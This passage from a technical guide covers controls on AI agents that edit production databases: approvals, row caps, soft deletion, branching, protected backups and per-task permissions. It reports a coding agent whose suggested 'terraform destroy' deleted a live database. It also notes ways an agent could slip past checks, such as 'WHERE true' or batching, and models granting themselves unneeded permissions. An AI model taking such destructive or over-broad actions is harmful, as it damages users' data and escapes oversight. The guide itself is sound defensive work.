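The same experiments confirmed that a ROLLBACK could not undo the agent's UPDATEs, because the SQL tool had committed each one before returning a result.

### Asking a person

The remaining operations can require approval before they run. Approval looks like the easiest control to add, and operators tend to overuse it.

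Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often their program would request approval by applying it to recordings of earlier agent tests. In the 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, set in simulated workplaces such as an airline and a shop, it would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent succeeded would have gone through without a request. A much simpler rule requiring approval for every write would have produced 1,895 requests, so sorting actions into classes didn't reduce the interruptions. The estimate is limited because all the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the requests.

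At that rate, a firm whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day (an illustrative figure) would receive about 1,575 requests. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take more than four hours a day. Most of the requests should be approved, so a reviewer who approved them all unread would usually be right and would save a lot of time. But that reviewer would also approve the requests that should be refused. This is called approval fatigue, and it means that each additional request makes the existing ones less useful as a safeguard.

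Showing people whether each action can be undone may not help much. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that people supervise less well when they only watch. They built an interface that marks an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and 37 people compared it with a chat interface. Participants trusted the new interface more and felt more able to recover from mistakes, although both interfaces replayed the same results. The comparison didn't test whether participants would catch more bad actions, and extra trust could make people less careful.

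An approval request is more useful if it gives the reviewer specifics to check. An employee who expects to delete about 9,000 customers might approve "Delete stale customers?" but would be alarmed by "Delete 56,000 customers and 168,000 notes?" Prisma 8 does something similar for changes to a database's structure. According to Madden, its db update command stops if a change would destroy data and lists each operation that would do so. Accepting the plan permits only the listed operations, whereas the older option permitted any data loss that followed. But users accept the plan with a command-line option, so an agent can accept it too unless something outside Prisma requires a person to do so.

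The approval also has to apply to the rows the reviewer saw. If the agent submits a condition for approval and runs the deletion an hour later, the condition may match different customers. The firm can avoid this by storing the list of customer numbers with the request and deleting only those customers' records. Preparing and reading a plan takes longer than clicking a button, but one plan can cover a whole job.

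### Capping rows and checking statements

A row cap limits how much one mistake can change, whether or not anyone understood the request. In PostgreSQL, the firm can use a trigger that counts the rows a DELETE has removed and, if there are more than 500, raises an error that cancels the whole statement. The cap also blocks legitimate large deletions, which leads an agent to split the work into batches. Because a limit on each statement stops one careless command but not an agent that keeps deleting in batches, a daily limit is more useful.

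The weakest check rejects a DELETE or UPDATE that has no condition. Prisma 8 offers this for queries that an application sends through it. The check rarely blocks legitimate work, since few jobs need to empty a table this way, but an agent can get past it by adding WHERE true, which matches every row. Prisma 8 also has a maxRows setting, but Madden describes it as a way to stop runaway queries, so an operator shouldn't rely on it to limit deletions without testing it.

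Each of these controls affects the illustrative clean-up differently:

| Control, used alone | Mistaken plan (56,000 customers) | Intended job (9,000 sign-ups) |
|---|---|---|
| No DELETE without a condition | Deletes all of them, since it has a condition | Unaffected |
| 500 rows per statement | Deletes all of them in 112 statements | Takes 18 statements |
| 500 rows per day | Deletes 500 on the first day | Takes 18 days |
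| 30-day delay | Deletes none for 30 days | Finishes 30 days later |
| Approval of a plan with row counts | Stops if the reviewer notices the number | Needs one approval |

### Soft deletion with a limit

The firm can combine a delay with a daily cap through soft deletion, which marks a row as deleted but leaves it in the table. It adds a deleted_at column to the customers table and gives the agent a procedure in place of its DELETE privilege:

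```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN deleted_at timestamptz;

CREATE FUNCTION mark_deleted(target bigint)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  PERFORM pg_advisory_xact_lock(500);
  IF (SELECT count(*) FROM public.customers
      WHERE deleted_at > now() - interval '1 day') >= 500
  THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Daily limit of 500 reached';
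  END IF;

  UPDATE public.customers c
  SET deleted_at = now()
  WHERE c.id = target
    AND c.deleted_at IS NULL
    AND NOT c.hold
    AND (c.last_login IS NULL
      OR c.last_login < now() - interval '24 months')
    AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM public.invoices i
                    WHERE i.customer_id = c.id);
END;
$$;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION mark_deleted(bigint) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION mark_deleted(bigint)
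  TO cleanup_agent;
REVOKE DELETE ON customers FROM cleanup_agent;
```

The lock makes simultaneous calls run one at a time, so two of them can't both go through when the limit allows only one more. The procedure repeats the rules on holds and login dates because the row-level policies don't apply inside it.

The condition on invoices is easy to overlook. Until now, a foreign key has prevented the agent from deleting a customer who has invoices, but it doesn't prevent the agent from marking that customer as deleted, because marking a row is an UPDATE. Without the condition, the agent could hide paying customers. For the same reason, marking a customer doesn't delete any notes.

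A separate job, running under its own role, permanently deletes rows 30 days after the date in deleted_at. The agent shouldn't have direct UPDATE access to that column, because it could enter a date from last year and the job would delete the customer's row that night.

Soft deletion complicates the firm's other software. Every query that lists customers has to leave out those marked as deleted, or the firm will keep sending them newsletters. Someone who signs up again may get an error because the old row still holds their email address. A customer who asks the firm to erase their data may also have a right to have it removed sooner than the 30-day schedule allows, so staff need a way to delete individual records early.

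The 500-row limit can also determine when the agent needs approval. The agent can do small clean-ups on its own, because the firm can restore any row it marks for deletion. For the 9,000 sign-ups, the agent submits a list with row counts, and an employee who approves the list raises the limit for that job. If the agent marks the wrong customers at 500 a day, it can mark 15,000 in the 30 days before the first permanent deletion. Only the permanent deletion is irreversible, and the firm can have the deletion job send its row count to the data's owner a few days before it runs.

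## Writing to a copy first and keeping backups out of reach

Soft deletion works for changes that somebody has written a procedure for. Merging duplicate customers or reorganising a table may take dozens of different statements, and nobody can list the affected rows beforehand. For such jobs, the agent can work on a database branch, which is an isolated, writable copy, and the firm can inspect the result before any of it reaches production.

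### A clean-up on a branch

At the illustrative firm, the clean-up would go like this:

1. The database team creates a branch of production and gives the agent a credential that works only there.
2. The agent makes its changes on the branch. The team can restore the agent's DELETE privilege for this, because the team can discard the branch.
3. A program compares the branch with the state it started from and lists the rows that differ.
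4. An employee reads the comparison and approves or rejects it.
5. A separate account merges the approved changes into production.

The agent must have no access to production while it works on the copy. In the Prisma incident Antipov reported, the agent had the live database's address and supplied it as the address of the disposable copy. A branch of a whole PostgreSQL server also includes the server's accounts and passwords, so the team should change the passwords on the branch.

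The approval step protects the data only to the extent that the agent is prevented from merging without it. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes a prototype on Bauplan, a commercial platform for processing large tables. Removing the agent's permission to merge forces a human review. The data's owner also writes a verifier, a program that examines a branch and returns yes or no. In the version described in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026), an engineer reviews the branch after it passes the verifier.

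The prototype's agents had to repair a data-processing job that failed because of incompatible software versions. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, couldn't do it, but their attempts didn't affect production. This single staged fault shows that the isolation worked, but it provides little evidence of how many bad changes a verifier would catch. At the example firm, a verifier could reject any branch that has lost a confirmed customer, but whoever wrote the verifier would already have to know that "stale" means unconfirmed.

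### Copying only what changes

A full copy of a large database is slow to make and doubles the storage. A copy-on-write branch avoids this by sharing all its stored data with the original at first. The system copies a piece of data only when the branch or the original changes it. A clean-up of customer records would therefore leave the firm's 12,000,000 web sessions (an illustrative figure) shared.

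*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, marks a point in the write-ahead log, PostgreSQL's running record of changes, and rebuilds the branch's data from the log as queries need it. Xata runs unmodified PostgreSQL on storage that lets branches share blocks. Dolt, modelled on the version-control program Git, stores tables as trees, so branches can share the parts that haven't changed. PostgreSQL 18 can clone a database's files by itself, but only on certain file systems and only when nobody is connected to the original, so the firm's website would have to disconnect each time.

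Holding one long transaction open works less well than writing to a copy. The agent would run BEGIN, make its changes, wait for approval and then run COMMIT. Other connections can't see uncommitted changes, so the reviewer would have to use the agent's own connection, and if that connection dropped, the changes would be lost. The transaction would also lock every row it had deleted, so a customer trying to log in might have to wait for the reviewer. Ang and colleagues add that a long transaction stops the database from clearing out old row versions and can't hold several named alternatives side by side.

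A short transaction is still a good way to test a single statement, since a tool can run the DELETE, report how many rows it deleted and roll back. Copying rows into a scratch table and reconciling them by hand is clumsier. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), which describes a branchable database that runs in a web browser, points out that this method invites errors and doesn't cover changes to the database's structure.

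### How agents use branches, and how databases cope

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper gives no absolute numbers, but the pattern fits an agent that tries several approaches and discards most of them.

Ang and colleagues tested whether current systems can handle five workloads: software development, reproducing failures, data cleaning, a tree search over possible plans, and a simulation with 1,000 branches. None of the six options they tried finished all five with a limit of two hours per workload.

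Neon gives each active branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast. But the hosted service allowed only 20 active branches at once, and Neon completed 26 of the 200 data-cleaning steps. Dolt creates branches almost instantly and completed all 200 steps, but its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated, at worst taking about 4,000 times as long as Neon's. In the tree search, Dolt completed 170 of 1,000 steps.

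The example clean-up needs one branch for about a day, and either system could handle that. The benchmark also leaves out other users of the database, so it doesn't test the hardest part of the firm's job, which is merging the branch into tables that customers and staff have changed in the meantime.

### Which systems can merge

Most products that advertise branches can copy data but can't compare or merge the copies. Of the production systems that Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt treats comparing and merging as basic operations. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that three popular services also lack these operations, and they add the missing commands to MatrixOne, a cloud database.

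| System | What it can do with a branch |
|---|---|
| Neon, Supabase, Snowflake | Copy and discard it, but not compare or merge its rows |
| Dolt | Compare and merge rows |
| MatrixOne with Git4Data | Compare and merge rows, through SQL |
| GitLake | Merge new versions of whole tables |

Git4Data's merge compares three versions of each row: the one both sides started from, the one on the branch and the one in the live table. If only one side has changed the row, the merge keeps that change. If both have changed it in different ways, the merge follows the option that the person merging chose beforehand. FAIL stops the merge, SKIP keeps the live row and ACCEPT takes the branch's row.

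Suppose the agent deletes a customer on the branch at 10:00, and the customer logs in to the live site at 11:00, which updates the login date. Using ACCEPT at 15:00 would delete a customer who had logged in that morning. For deletions, the firm should use FAIL or SKIP.

A merge can also go wrong without a conflict. If a member of staff issues an invoice to that customer at 11:00, the invoice changes one table in production, while the branch has changed another. No row has changed on both sides, but the merged database would contain an invoice without a customer. Gou and colleagues list such violations, in which two changes that are harmless on their own break a rule together, among the problems they have not yet solved.

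Speed is less of an obstacle. Git4Data cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds with 314 KB of extra storage, while an ordinary copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. After 1,000 rows had changed, its comparison took 0.19 seconds, while an equivalent SQL query took 316 seconds. It also finished the 1,000-branch simulation in 400 seconds, which Dolt couldn't finish in two hours. The system's developers ran these tests themselves.

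GitLake is the branching layer of Bauplan's platform. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *GitLake* that 95 per cent of its branches take no more than about 80 milliseconds to create, and that only ten in 100,000 attempted merges conflict. That conflict rate wouldn't apply to the illustrative firm, whose staff and customers edit rows all day. GitLake's tables come from code, so conflicts arise only when two people change the same code.

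Sheng and colleagues also used a formal model to search for ways to break their design, and found one. In this case, a job updates one table, fails before it reaches the next, and leaves its branch open for investigation. Another agent starts a new branch from it and later merges that into production, which then has a mix of new and old tables. The researchers haven't settled on a remedy. Until there is one, whoever approves a merge should check that the branch began from a sound version of production.

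The example firm uses PostgreSQL, so its branch will probably come from a service that can't merge. Replacing production with the branch would discard everything staff and customers had written since the branch began. Instead, the firm can pass the approved customer numbers to the `mark_deleted` procedure in production. The procedure checks holds, login dates and invoices again, so it won't mark the customer who came back at 11:00 as deleted.

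### A difference too large to read

In this illustration, the agent's mistaken plan deletes 224,000 rows on the branch (56,000 customers and 168,000 notes), more than any employee will read. Sheng and colleagues predict that "verification will soon be the bottleneck", because agents can produce branches faster than people can check them.

A summary works better than a list if it separates the rows that should go from those that shouldn't. The database team can save the customers table on the branch before the agent connects, in a schema the agent can't open, and count the missing customers by type afterwards:

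```sql
-- before the agent connects
CREATE SCHEMA review;
CREATE TABLE review.customers_before AS
  TABLE customers;

-- after the agent finishes
SELECT b.confirmed_at IS NOT NULL AS confirmed,
       count(*) AS deleted
FROM review.customers_before b
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = b.id
WHERE c.id IS NULL
GROUP BY b.confirmed_at IS NOT NULL;
```

The query returns two lines: 9,000 deleted customers who never confirmed and 47,000 who did. The employee who asked for the clean-up would see the mistake at once. Grouped by country, the same 56,000 deletions might look reasonable, so the person who set the task should choose the grouping. The query counts only deletions, so checking a job that edits values also requires comparing the columns.

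### Effects outside the branch

Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions outside the database, such as sending an email. Suppose the firm's application sends a farewell message and closes the customer's payment account whenever a customer row is deleted. If a test copy of the application runs against the branch with the live email and payment credentials, the agent's 56,000 deletions will send 56,000 real messages. The test copy therefore needs dummy credentials, and the application should send the real messages only after the merge.

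Restoring the agent to an earlier point can repeat such effects. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 frameworks for building agents and found that none ensured that each tool call took effect exactly once. In one reported case, a set of agents ran twice and resent its emails. Research has mostly neglected recovery of any kind. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) reviewed offered a rollback mechanism.

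The agent's working memory is outside the branch as well. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose Python program has stored a description of the tables. If the team reverts only the database, the program keeps using the old description. Restarting the agent's session along with the branch avoids this.

*Agentic Data Environments* also distinguishes protecting a system's state from protecting its data. Branching protects only the state, because a branch of the firm's database holds the same 200,000 customers' details as production. The agent should therefore get wider permission to write on a branch than in production, but no wider permission to read. In production it can read only three columns of the customers table. If the firm gave it the owner's role on the branch because nothing there can break, it could read every staff note.

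Old branches are also a privacy problem. Ang and colleagues measured storage and found that Dolt keeps the full history of its data even after somebody deletes a branch. A firm that promises to erase a customer's data has to find out how its own system handles data from deleted branches.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

A branch can't protect production from an agent that can delete the server. The firm then depends on its backups, which the same command may also delete. This happened on 26 February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in early March in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata.

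Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description and records the resources it manages in a state file. Claude advised a separate Terraform setup for the new site, but Grigorev used one setup for both sites to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

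1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create them all again. Grigorev stopped it partway.
2. He asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
3. He copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the one that described production.
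4. The agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run.

The command deleted the production database, the network and the load balancers. One table in the database contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots. Grigorev could see in the AWS console that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it. AWS support had a copy that customers can't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

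Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake by itself produced only duplicates. Production was at risk because the agent had a credential that allowed it to delete production, and because Grigorev approved a command without seeing what it would remove. A list of the resources to be removed would have included the course database.

### Backups the agent can't delete

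Grigorev's snapshots disappeared because AWS deleted them along with the database, and PocketOS's backups had been in the same volume as its data. Backups therefore belong in a separate account that the agent's computer has no login for. Grigorev now exports a backup every night to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls. But he told Rootly that he had kept a single AWS account because a second would be too much work for one person, which is less of an obstacle for a firm with several employees. An agent with administrator rights in Grigorev's account could still delete both the database and the exports.

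The backup job should be able to add files but not delete or overwrite them, because an agent may find the job's credential. An agent with that credential could fill the storage with junk, but existing backups would survive.

The backups also need a retention lock. In its strictest form, the lock prevents anyone, even an administrator, from deleting a file before a set date. Ordinary deletion protection is weaker because somebody can switch it off from the command line, as Grigorev acknowledges after enabling it in both Terraform and AWS. The firm can't remove one customer from a locked backup on request, so the lock should be as short as is safe. The firm should also keep a list of erased customer numbers so that it can delete those customers' data again after a restore.

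The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the production data while trying to repair a lagging replica of the database. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) reports that several of GitLab's backup systems turned out to be unusable. The company recovered using a snapshot made for staging six hours earlier.

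Grigorev now tests restoring his backup every day. At about 3 a.m. a script builds a new database from the night's backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another script counts the rows in one table and then stops the database, which is kept as a spare until the next day's copy replaces it. The count shows only that one table is readable, so the illustrative firm should compare all four tables with production, try the application against the copy, and record how long the restore took. Each spare copy holds real customer data and needs the same protection as the original.

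### Recovery to a point in time

Restoring from a nightly backup can lose almost a day's work. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by also saving the write-ahead log. The operator restores the last full backup from before the mistake and replays the log up to a chosen moment.

Suppose the illustrative firm makes its backup at 02:00 and issues 24 invoices an hour, day and night. At 14:00 an agent with a forgotten DELETE privilege removes the 56,000 customer records and their notes, and somebody notices at 16:30.

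| Recovery | Invoices lost (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Replace production with the 02:00 backup | 348 |
| Replace production with its state just before 14:00 | 60 |
| Rebuild that state in a separate database and copy back only the missing rows | 0 |

Replacing the production database brings the deleted customers back but erases what everyone else wrote after the chosen moment. According to Waghmare and Sufi, anyone who claims that data can be restored has to show, among other things, that later work is protected. Only the third method protects it. That method takes longer, and a person has to resolve any conflicts, such as a deleted customer who signed up again at 15:00 with the same email address.

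The saved log may be missing the most recent changes. If the whole server disappears at 14:00 and the log in the backup account ends at 13:55, the firm loses five minutes of work, or two invoices. The saved log needs the same separate account and lock as the backups, because if it is lost, the firm can restore only the 02:00 copy.

The firm also has to keep its backups and the log for longer than it takes to notice a mistake. If it keeps only seven days of each, the last good copy may be gone before a long-absent customer comes back and notices the mistake.

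## Deriving permissions from each task

Backups and branches limit the damage from a mistaken clean-up, but they don't narrow the agent's permissions. At the illustrative firm, the agent has the same role for every clean-up job, so it can still mark 56,000 customers as deleted when this month's job covers only 9,000. The firm could instead work out which permissions each task needs when it arrives and withdraw them when it ends.

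### Why a role is wider than a task

Companies usually grant permissions by role because changing an employee's access for every task would take too much staff time. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that this reason doesn't apply to agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions before the work starts.

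Whether a permission is excessive depends on the user's request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. The paper examines skills, packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. When a user asks for a graph of the past week from a skill that tracks periods of concentrated work, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account. This would be legitimate if the user had asked for it. Of 68,312 public skills, 6,590 led agents to take excessive actions.

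A permission can also outlast the step that required it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a second file for only part of its task. An ordinary list of permitted files would leave that file accessible until the task ends. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access for that step and revokes it afterwards. The agent can request only access that the task's contract already lists. In the clean-up job, the agent could similarly have read access while it looks for unconfirmed sign-ups, and get permission to delete them only after somebody has approved the result.

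### Rules that a person writes

The most direct method is for a person to write down which tool calls a task permits. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, designed a rule language for this purpose. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments. In simplified form, the rules for deleting two customers might be:

```
allow count_customers
allow mark_deleted when { target in [10417, 10932] }
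```

Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. A firm can also write policies that apply to every task, such as a ban on emailing customers. The rules for a single task can't override such a ban.

Few firms could write new rules by hand for every request, so Progent can have a model draft them. The model first sees only the request and the list of tools, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when:

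A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*)

To test whether a proposed change widens the policy, Progent uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is one, the change needs approval. Suppose the agent reads a support ticket containing a request to delete customer 48213. If the model then tries to add that number to the rules, the addition has to wait for approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of the proposed changes widened the policy.

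With drafted policies, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, even though the researchers had set Progent to approve every widening of permissions. On ASB, another collection of attacks, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by people reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero.

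That zero depends on people writing the right rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees require complete and correct policies, and that people make mistakes writing them. The tests also assumed a well-meaning user with a clear request. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead to a policy that allows too much.

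Written rules can also control the order of steps. The policies in *AGENTCAP* (2026) can require an agent to gather certain information before it writes anything. The illustrative firm could require its agent to count the matching customers before marking any as deleted. That would at least put the count, 56,000, in the log before the damage began.

### Translating a request into exact calls

A model can also translate a user's request into the calls that the request permits. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues built a system called PAuth that does this (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026). Under OAuth, a user can let an agent make bank transfers, but the permission covers any amount and any recipient. A spending cap doesn't solve the problem. If a company caps payments at $500 and a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap would still allow a payment of $499, which the user didn't authorize.

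In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it. Both banks receive the signed text.
2. A model at Chase translates the request into a short program. It sees only the request and the descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious web page can't influence it.
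3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the one call that Chase should expect, called a slice. Here the slice is a transfer from the user's Chase account to the Citi card, for the balance divided by four, provided that the balance is over 1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, which is a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and accepts the call.

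If the agent requests $301 or names a different recipient, the call doesn't match the slice, and Chase asks the user whether to allow it. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so a user who approves without reading can still authorise the wrong payment.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. With the original wording, only 71 of the tasks ran without a question to the user. One of the original requests was to update a rent payment, but it didn't give the new amount. When the wording included every necessary value, all 100 tasks ran without a question. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls with both wordings.

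The other 29 tasks show how much PAuth depends on the wording of the request. It treats any value the agent must look up in a file as unknown, and no actual value matches an unknown one. The agent can copy the value into the request and ask the user to sign the new text, but then the user has to check it. Sharma and colleagues assume the request is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

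PAuth extends an MCP server, so the illustrative firm could use it without changing PostgreSQL. As with any check in the server, the database role would still have to set the outer limit on what the agent can do.

### Predicting permissions with a classifier

Noyan used a classifier, a model that assigns items to fixed categories, to predict which of 15 permissions a task needs, such as reading a database or sending external email. The data consisted of 600 task prompts for an invented company with six departments, with 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each prompt was labelled with the fewest permissions that would suffice.

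The system grants a permission only if the department's role includes it and the classifier predicts that the task needs it. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk, with 3 points for the most dangerous, 2 for the middle group and 1 for the least dangerous. All 15 together come to 31 points. The results show how much of that exposure each method removed on the test prompts:

| Permissions granted | Weighted exposure removed |
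|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% |
| Those in the department's role | 27.9% |
| Those the classifier predicts | 84.2% |
| Those in both | 84.4% |

The difference between 27.9 and 84.4 per cent is strong evidence that these roles granted much more than the tasks needed. But the score also rises when a system wrongly withholds a permission, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. Adding the role to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points only because the classifier then withheld a needed permission from each of two tasks. Noyan's other figures imply that a perfect classifier would have removed at most about 86 per cent of permissions, since the tasks needed the rest. The 84.4 per cent is close to that limit partly because the permissions wrongly withheld offset those wrongly granted.

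An over-grant gives a task a permission it doesn't need, and an under-grant withholds one it does. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small model trained on the 500 prompts, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six examples:

| Model | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

At RoBERTa's recommended setting, which is slightly stricter, database reads accounted for 25 per cent of all over-grants, and for 34 per cent after weighting by risk. Noyan attributes this to a single "database read" permission that covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting the permission by sensitivity could separate them, much as data-class labels do, but a better classifier couldn't. Deletion has the same problem, since a classifier that correctly let the clean-up job delete customer records would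 not limit which ones.

Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a model would be fit for deployment only if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lacked a permission they needed (an under-grant) and precision was at least 0.90. Precision is the proportion of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings tried. RoBERTa's strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941 but had under-grants in 27 per cent of tasks. Haiku's loosest setting had under-grants in 10 per cent of tasks, but its precision was only 0.697. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved cases gave RoBERTa a precision of 0.940, with under-grants in 18 per cent of tasks.

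Noyan also tried banning risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task. The bans made no difference when the trained classifier granted the permissions, because it never granted a banned pair. Without the classifier, they reduced the exposure of three departments' roles by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but would have blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions. A check that acts only when an agent tries to use the second permission should let those tasks run, though Noyan hasn't tested one.

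All 600 prompts were legitimate, and the training and test prompts came from the same six departments. The results therefore don't show how the classifier would handle manipulated requests or requests from departments outside its training data.

### Weighing over-grants against under-grants

Excess permissions do no harm until the agent misuses them, so a firm may not notice them for months. It will notice missing permissions at once, because the job stops or the agent asks for more access. If the illustrative firm's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, missing permissions in 21 per cent of them would cause 210 interruptions a day, and staff would soon press for looser settings.

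Loosening RoBERTa's settings from the strictest to the loosest raised the share of tasks with every permission they needed from 73 to 84 per cent, but more than doubled the weighted over-grants, from 0.42 to 0.97 points per task. A single threshold for all permissions works poorly because an unnecessary right to delete customer records matters far more than an unnecessary right to read a help page. The recommended setting requires a confidence of 0.8 for the most dangerous permissions and 0.4 for the least dangerous. The firm could also require a person to approve every grant of deletion rights, since a delayed clean-up would do it little harm.

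The idea of the smallest sufficient permission also has a limit. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the published permission tables of Google and of Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services. One Google task is to read a project's details in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Either of two permissions will do:

| Permission | Operations covered | Services covered | Can it change data? |
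|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery access | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| Read-only access to the cloud platform | 565 | 27 | No |

Neither permission contains the other, so which one is smaller depends on whether the firm worries more about disclosure or damage. For an agent that might delete things, the read-only permission is safer even though it covers nearly twice as many operations. Xu found no single smallest permission for 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2 per cent of the Google tasks. These tasks came from the structure of the tables, so the percentages don't show how often working agents face such a choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission.

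### Agents that choose their own permissions

An agent that requests its own permissions may select a riskier set than it needs, although this approach would be simpler because the agent produces the plan. Xu gave six leading models lists of permission sets, each sufficient for the task. In 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions, the models selected a set from which no permission could be removed without making it insufficient. In 22.1 per cent, however, another set on the list was as good or better on all four risk measures.

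Agents make worse decisions about permissions when a request interrupts their work. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on phone tasks in 1,072 trials, with a permission pop-up at the third step. Some requests were necessary for the task and others were not. An unnecessary one might be a clock app asking for the microphone, so that the user could stop alarms by voice, when the agent was only setting an alarm. The models granted between 25.6 per cent (GPT-5) and 69.2 per cent (a Gemini model) of the unnecessary requests.

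The current task affected these decisions even when the pop-up stayed the same. In one experiment, a calendar app asked for the user's contacts so it could share playlists. The four models together allowed this in 6 of 41 trials while playing music and in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. The request was unnecessary in both cases, but in the second it came from the app the agent was using.

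Stricter instructions reduced over-grants but increased under-grants. When the researchers told the models to work through whether each permission was strictly necessary, unnecessary approvals fell to 1.5 per cent or less for every model. But approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 67.6 to 16.2 per cent for GPT-5 and from 100 to 31.8 per cent for Gemini.

Page design can have a similar effect without any attacker. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, gave three agents web tasks that required them to choose how much access to grant. When the page highlighted and preselected the broadest option, the agents completed 98 to 100 per cent of the tasks but chose the minimum permission in only 12 to 40 per cent. An operator who checked only whether tasks were completed would have missed the excess permissions. An agent that creates its own token on a hosting company's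 website could easily come across a page like this.

Adding a separate check raised correct choices to between 96 and 100 per cent, with almost no loss of completed tasks. A second call to the same model read the options as text, without seeing the page, and its choice was used if the two still disagreed after reconsidering. The result covers only simple tasks with a single permission to choose, but it supports making access decisions away from the screen or half-finished task that is influencing the agent.

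An agent that hands work to sub-agents also has to decide what each one may use. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) explains why ordinary training doesn't teach this well. A record of a successful task shows which files a sub-agent opened but not which ones it needed, and a sub-agent with access to everything will often succeed. The researchers therefore used written procedures, which specify the tools and files for each step, to create training examples with narrow permissions. They removed the procedures before training, so the model had to learn to infer the permissions from the task.

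| Measure (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of workspace permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

Access can therefore become narrower while results improve. But even after training, much of the workspace access the agent granted was unnecessary by this measure. Such an agent can propose permissions for its sub-agents, as long as ordinary software stops it from granting more access than the firm has given it.

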